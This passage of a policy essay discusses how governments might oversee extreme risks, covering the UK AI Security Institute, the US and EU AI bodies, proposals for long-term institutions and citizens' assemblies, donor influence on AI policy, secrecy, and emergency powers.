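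People who accept such a large pay cut presumably care about the work, which is good for AISI, but their future job prospects could still influence them. A researcher who hopes to join Anthropic in two years has a reason to be tactful about Anthropic's models now. In the United States, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic soon after leaving in early 2025. Nobody has shown that she or anyone at AISI softened a finding, and AISI's published criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic models is some evidence that its staff don't. People also leave for non-profits, as one former AISI adviser did, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

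In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee member questioned the government about its reliance on AI companies' voluntary commitments. The member also raised concerns about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, taking a global lobbying role.

Staff should not test a company's models if they own shares in it or are discussing a job there, and senior testers should wait six months before joining a company whose models they have assessed. This would be better than banning moves to AI companies, which would make hiring nearly impossible. The government could pay senior testers during the wait. At the top of AISI's pay range, that would cost about £72,500 a person, which is cheap for a body with a £66 million budget.

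An extreme-risk institute would face the same problem on a smaller scale, since its only AI expert would be easy to hire away and hard to replace. It would probably do better to borrow AISI's specialists for particular projects than to compete with AISI for staff.

### The American centre

The American equivalent now has a rather different purpose. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the commerce department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre became AI companies' main point of contact in government. It continued to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and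 began assessing foreign AI systems.

By November 2026 the US institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press puts its budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. That is very little for the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. It made the White House's September demand to test models first look ambitious. The figure probably understates American capacity, because intelligence agencies and national laboratories can also test models.

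The centre's work has changed less than its name. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Technical staff in both countries evidently kept working together while their political leaders disagreed about regulation.

In October 2026 Donald Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. An official with the president's backing could settle disputes between agencies, which a small testing centre in the commerce department cannot do. In that respect the role is closer to a government chief risk officer than to an institute, though it covers only one technology. It also depends heavily on the president's interest, since even the White House pandemic office, which Congress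 established by law, lost all its staff.

### Europe's legal powers

The European Commission's AI Office, set up in 2024, has the legal powers that AISI lacks. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful models have further duties to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

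Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

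These powers have been in force for only a few months, and companies have until August 2027 to make models already on sale in August 2025 comply. To order a recall that would survive a court challenge, the office would also need evidence as good as AISI's results on Zero Energy, and EU pay scales make it hard to hire the people who could produce it. Britain has the better-known laboratory but lacks the EU's legal powers, so each would gain from the other's help. An agreement that let the office use AISI's tests would be cheaper than building a second AISI in Brussels.

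The office is no more independent than AISI, since it is part of the Commission, which also wants Europe's AI industry to succeed. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to dangerous models. But neither the panel nor the office inspects European governments' preparations for an AI disaster, so the EU has not created the institute Ord proposed either.

### One technology or every risk

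AISI's record is good evidence for specialist bodies. A general institute with one AI expert could not have spent five months building a simulated network, and without such tests the government would have had to rely much more on OpenAI's own judgement. Specialists also attract other specialists, because a researcher who leaves a leading company wants capable colleagues as well as a salary. A specialist body can also keep up with its subject, while a committee that covered volcanoes and food shortages as well as AI would soon fall behind. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, which would mean almost a sixfold increase in a year.

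The first drawback is that some dangers cross the boundaries between specialists. AISI studies whether AI models can help someone design a pathogen, but it does not run the health service or inspect companies that sell synthetic DNA. In March 2026 a parliamentary question (published by Parallel Parliament) concerned how AISI learns about incidents involving autonomous AI systems in critical infrastructure. A power company's regulator, for example, might treat such an incident as an engineering fault without realising that AISI would want to know about it.

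Specialists can close some of these gaps by working together, as AISI and the NCSC do. They will find it harder to solve the second problem, that nobody compares the risks. AISI's budget is £660 million over ten years. On the assumptions used earlier for Britain, this spending would cover its cost if it reduced the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 1 in 100,000. A reduction of that size seems plausible, but this doesn't show whether the next £10 million should go to AISI, to protecting the grid or to checking orders for DNA, and AISI's directors can't be expected to recommend spending it on the grid instead.

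The danger is that money will go to the risk with the most impressive institute. AISI can produce a striking new result every few months, whereas the threat of a solar storm looks much the same from year to year. This may partly explain why AI has a laboratory with more than 100 technical staff while the two-person grid unit Ord proposed still does not exist. AI probably deserves more money than most other risks, since both groups in the forecasting tournament ranked it as the most likely cause of human extinction. But no independent body compared the alternatives before ministers decided how to divide the money.

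The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* takes a middle position on regulation, proposing new institutions to evaluate the most advanced models, more money and AI expertise for existing regulators, and perhaps some shared capacity. This would spread knowledge beyond AISI but still cover only AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would give AISI more to do, including helping to develop Britain's AI-testing industry, but they warn against overstretching its technical staff. If those tasks might already be too much, AISI should not also take on pandemics and solar storms.

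A small general institute would make more sense as an addition to AISI than as a replacement for it. It could use AISI's experiments instead of repeating them. For example, it could ask AISI how likely an AI model was to break into a hospital's network, ask the NCSC how well hospitals were protected, and then visit a few hospitals to see whether they could treat patients with their computers switched off. It could compare the results with similar tests for solar storms and pandemics, and tell ministers where more money would do the most good. A staff of 13 might be nearly enough for this work.

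## Who should decide how much extreme risk a society accepts?

An institute that told ministers where their next £10 million would do the most good would be making moral judgements as well as scientific ones. Suppose the money could either protect hospitals against a solar storm or slightly reduce a tiny chance of human extinction. The better choice depends on the probabilities, but also on how much living people owe to people who may never be born, a question on which engineers and virologists have no special authority.

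The democratic objection to long-term bodies is that, if they could bind ministers, voters would lose control of how much risk to accept, a question on which their opinions are as good as anyone's. Voters pay for precautions through taxes and bills, and they have to obey any restrictions. If they dislike how ministers weigh these burdens against future dangers, they can elect different ministers. They can't vote out the head of an independent institute, who can claim to speak for future generations without being contradicted by them.

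In Britain, the chancellor sets the inflation target and the Bank of England only decides how to meet it. Supporters of independent bodies often point to central banks as a model, but no elected politician has set a target for extreme risks.

Britain has come closest with industrial accidents. The inspector at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station asked the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, to publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. Its later guidance suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should have less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening in any year. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study gave a figure 15 times higher for a large human-caused epidemic. The comparison is loose, because one figure is for a single site and the other is for the whole world.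 Still, officials chose the industrial figure and published it for others to criticise, while nobody ever decided to accept the epidemic risk.

### Informing, delaying and forbidding

How serious the objection is depends on what the body can do. For example, a party might win an election on a promise to sell the country's emergency fuel reserve and use the money to cut fuel duty, and then introduce a bill to do so.

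A body that could only inform would publish an estimate of how long hospitals could run their generators without the reserve. Ministers could still sell the reserve, and voters could judge them with better information. This raises few democratic objections, as long as critics can check the estimate and respond to it.

A body that could delay the bill for six months would give MPs time to read the estimate. But a six-month delay near the end of a parliament could stop the bill from passing. Members of the Knesset resented Israel's commissioner for this reason, although he could not reject a bill outright.

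If the body could forbid the sale, voters could not get the sale they had voted for, whichever party they chose. They would have to change the law that created the body, which a constitution might make very difficult. Courts also overrule elected governments, but they apply a written law and hear from both sides. A body that blocked a bill because it feared a catastrophe would be relying on its own forecast, which other experts might reject.

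Ord's officer and institute could not block ministers' decisions, so the objection is much weaker against his plan than against some philosophers' proposals. It still has some force, because advisers influence which dangers ministers consider.

### Trustees for future citizens

Defenders of long-term bodies reply that present voters also impose decisions on future people, who cannot hold them accountable. Emmelhainz, in *Intergenerational Legitimacy*, argues that a decision is partly illegitimate if those making it ignore its effects on future generations. On this view, experts who represent those generations make democracy more complete.

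In *Representing future generations*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010) gives a more cautious version. He calls democracy's bias towards living people "presentism" and accepts that it has a good side, since democracies are less inclined to sacrifice a whole generation for a distant utopia. But future citizens will have to live under laws they had no say in, and some of the damage will be irreversible.

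Thompson doubts that anyone can represent the full range of future people's interests, partly because we know little about what they will want. Another obstacle is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A wasteful energy policy changes how people live and therefore which children they have. Those children's descendants can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would not exist.

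He avoids both difficulties by giving trustees the narrower job of protecting future citizens' ability to govern themselves. In the less demanding version of his principle, each generation should leave later ones at least as much capacity to make collective decisions as it has. His trustees could temporarily stop a law that would seriously damage this capacity, but an independent court would have to review their challenge. They could also make governments justify any harm to future democracy in a "posterity impact statement". Thompson presents these powers as speculation, not firm proposals.

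His principle suits the worst risks well. Extinction would end self-government, so a trustee could object to a government's neglect of engineered pandemics without guessing what people will want in 2200. The trustee would also have to oppose permanent mass surveillance, even if it made a pandemic less likely. But the principle doesn't settle how much people should pay for protection now. A determined trustee could also apply it too broadly, since almost any large disaster weakens a government somewhat.

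In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill argue that future people matter as much as living ones and will probably outnumber us by thousands or millions to one. They conclude that governments neglect most of the people their decisions affect, partly through ignorance and partly because elections reward quick results.

For the near future, John and MacAskill propose only measures that would inform political decisions. Research institutes would choose their own subjects, and legislators would have to publish the long-term effects of their bills. A "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens would give the government non-binding advice. Members would serve for about two years and might earn as much as national legislators.

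They suggest going much further over the coming decades and centuries by creating an upper house devoted to future generations. Every law would need its consent. Most members would be randomly chosen citizens, and their pensions would depend on how well their decisions turned out decades later.

As safeguards, John and MacAskill note that neither house could pass a law alone and that a constitution would protect living people's rights. But requiring both houses to agree would give the upper house a lasting advantage. Once both had passed a tax to fund a precaution, the elected house could not repeal it without the upper house's consent, even if voters had come to hate it.

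The pensions would also be a poor incentive to prevent extinction. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to cut the members' pensions, and if it never came, members who had done nothing to prevent it might still be paid in full. John has since proposed a futures assembly whose members would later be rewarded for promoting future people's welfare, but this has the same weakness. The upper house is best treated as speculative, which is how the authors describe it.

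### Whose values define the risk?

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp (2021) made the more basic objection that a small group with unusual moral views had defined the study of existential risk for everyone else. They had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, two of the field's main research centres.

Cremer and Kemp begin with an influential definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which treats a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By this definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would be a catastrophe, as would nuclear extinction. They trace this view to three beliefs: that technologically enhanced beings could have more valuable lives than ours, that a larger total of happiness is always better, and that the distant future should often decide what we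 do now. Probably few people hold all three. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief.

They then argue that these beliefs affect policy. Someone who thinks humanity's future depends on advanced technology will prefer making AI safe to stopping it. *Future Proof*, by Ord and colleagues, recommended research on AI safety. Cremer and Kemp ask why such work so seldom involves considering moratoriums or asking citizens what they want.

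The best reply is that people can want to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone without holding these beliefs. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would probably agree on preventing extinction, and Shulman and Thornley count only people alive today in their economic case for prevention. The criticism therefore does little to weaken the case for checking DNA orders or protecting the grid. It matters more when people agree about the danger but not the remedy, as they do over whether to halt AI development.

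Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of what might happen from the moral question of how bad it would be. An extreme-risk institute could easily do this. Each report could first give the expected deaths and costs among people alive today, and then show whether counting future generations would change the advice. A minister who didn't care about the distant future could ignore the second part.

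### What citizens' assemblies could decide

Graham Smith (2023), a political scientist at the University of Westminster, complains in *Deepening Democracy for the Long Term* that most designs for long-term government give more power to people who already have it. He would rather involve the public. He argues that people from different backgrounds would notice different dangers to future generations, that voters would more readily accept hard decisions they had helped to make, and that the habit of taking part is itself worth passing on.

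Smith argues that whether the public is short-sighted, the usual objection to letting it decide, depends on how people are asked. A citizens' assembly gives randomly selected people time to question experts and think carefully. Members also have to justify their views to strangers, which makes selfish arguments harder to defend.

Citizens' assemblies have a mixed record. An Irish assembly led to the 2018 referendum that removed a constitutional ban on abortion. In British Columbia, an assembly recommended a new voting system in 2004, and nearly 58% of voters supported it the next year, short of the 60% the government required. In Mehr Demokratie's interview *Citizens' assemblies are real utopias*, Smith admits that many assemblies have had less effect than he and others hoped. One reason is that nobody follows up their proposals. When French politicians debated a €9 tax on plane tickets,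 few people knew that a citizens' convention had suggested it.

Making an assembly's decisions binding would solve that problem but revive the democratic objection, because voters can't remove randomly chosen members either. Smith recognises the difficulty, and in Smith's story about a future national assembly, people are still arguing over whether its decisions should be binding. Hyams (2022) looks for criteria for choosing representatives that future generations could accept, but that acceptance can only be hypothetical.

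An assembly would be most useful for setting a target, which extreme risks lack. For a severe solar storm, engineers might offer the choice of restoring power within three weeks for £2 a year on each household's bill, within a week for £10, or within three days for £40 (these figures are invented). Members would recommend one, Parliament would vote on it, and the extreme-risk institute would test whether the country could meet the target. The engineers would still have a lot of influence because they would choose the options, so a parliamentary committee should choose experts who disagree with one another.

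### Who pays for the advice?

The leading British proposals come from a fairly small circle of people. Ord's co-authors on *Future Proof* came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), and John and MacAskill thank him for comments on their paper. Lord Rees, a member of the 2021 Lords committee, co-founded CSER with the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, among others. CLTR describes itself as independent and non-partisan. Among several sources of inspiration, it lists some ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

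The circle has also relied on a few rich donors. Cremer and Kemp report that Ord's Future of Humanity Institute had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy by December 2021. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Shared donors could explain why AI is so prominent in these plans, but not why there is demand for someone to check the government's preparations, because the Public Accounts Committee and the Covid-19 Inquiry reached similar conclusions by studying what had gone wrong.

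Reporters have found more direct evidence of donors' influence in Washington. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow in their office. Critics feared the fellows would steer Congress towards speculative dangers and away from bias, misinformation and other existing harms. They also thought licences for advanced AI would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

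The people named in the article rejected most of this. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or select fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. A 2022 document had said the programme would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophes, but did not require any particular worldview. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said financial gain did not motivate the organisation and strict rules would cost the largest companies most. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity.

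Fortune (2023) summarised the findings as covert influence. That was partly unfair, because Horizon's website listed where fellows worked, but a senator's constituents would not have known who first paid for the scheme.

Jason Matheny's career shows how closely funders, think tanks and government can overlap. He was the first director of a Georgetown University think tank that depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, then worked in the White House and later became chief executive of RAND. In spring 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Matheny told a staff meeting that October that RAND's analysis had informed export controls and a forthcoming presidential action.

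RAND says its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. Its 2024 assessment of global catastrophic risk is some evidence for this, because a donor who wanted to alarm Congress would not have liked the cautious chapter on AI.

The reporting gives good evidence that Open Philanthropy's money bought access, and Matheny's remark suggests the access mattered. The reporting doesn't show that anyone changed a finding to please a donor. The more likely problem is that one donor supported many of the researchers, think tanks and congressional staff who worked on the subject, so ministers or senators could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

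This influence also had limits. The AI Now Institute argues that worries about human extinction crowded out action on present harms in 2023, but also describes how quickly Washington then turned against regulation. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Open Philanthropy of funding alarm about AI. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that it supported nonpartisan work to manage the risks and believed AI could do enormous good. Sacks was not a neutral critic either, because he has close ties to technology investors.

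Zwetsloot said that government offices would ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. This is a good argument for publicly funding an extreme-risk institute. Until one exists, ministers should at least publish who pays each outside adviser.

### Secrets

Voters can't judge a warning if they can't see the evidence for it, and some evidence is too dangerous to publish. In 2011 laboratories in the Netherlands and the United States altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods, then changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and both papers appeared in 2012. Supporters of publication said the details would help scientists recognise dangerous mutations in the wild, while critics said they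 would help someone make a weapon. A few scientists, editors and officials decided how much risk everyone else would bear.

Secrecy has drawbacks too. Cremer and Kemp argue that fear of nuclear war led the United States to surround its armed forces and intelligence agencies with unprecedented secrecy. They doubt this secrecy did much to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but they think it weakened democratic control of the military.

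An institute could often publish a result without the method. For example, it could report that 12 of 40 DNA suppliers had filled a test order for part of a dangerous virus, without naming the virus or the suppliers. Voters would learn that the checks were failing, and the report would be of little use to an attacker.

Somebody outside the institute would have to examine the rest. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee is an obvious candidate, but the prime minister has to clear its reports before publication. Boris Johnson received its report on Russian interference in October 2019 but did not release it before that December's election, and it came out in July 2020. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer from outside government who has access to classified papers, may be a better model. A similar reviewer for extreme risks would need help from two or three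 security-cleared scientists from outside the institute. The law should set a deadline for publishing the reviewer's reports.

### Emergency powers

A government that believes a catastrophe is close may claim powers it would never get in normal times, and keep them afterwards. Cremer and Kemp call this the "stomp reflex". The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where leaders used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the disaster's severity. That may be partly because governments that are already failing use more of these powers.

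People could invoke the risk of human extinction to justify almost anything. Bostrom has considered a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can stop anyone from building a weapon that would destroy civilisation. He presented this as a response to technologies that might never exist, but Cremer and Kemp worry that an aspiring autocrat would find it useful.

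Still, a badly prepared government is probably more likely to rely on emergency powers. British ministers had to improvise a lockdown in 2020. The first rules for England took effect on 26 March, but the House of Commons did not debate them until 4 May. Ministers made them under a public health law rather than the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which requires Parliament to approve emergency regulations within seven days and makes them expire after 30 days.

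A government chief risk officer could ask each department to list the emergency powers its plans depend on, how long it would need them and what it could do in advance to avoid using them. Parliament could then debate and limit those powers before a disaster makes objecting to them look reckless.
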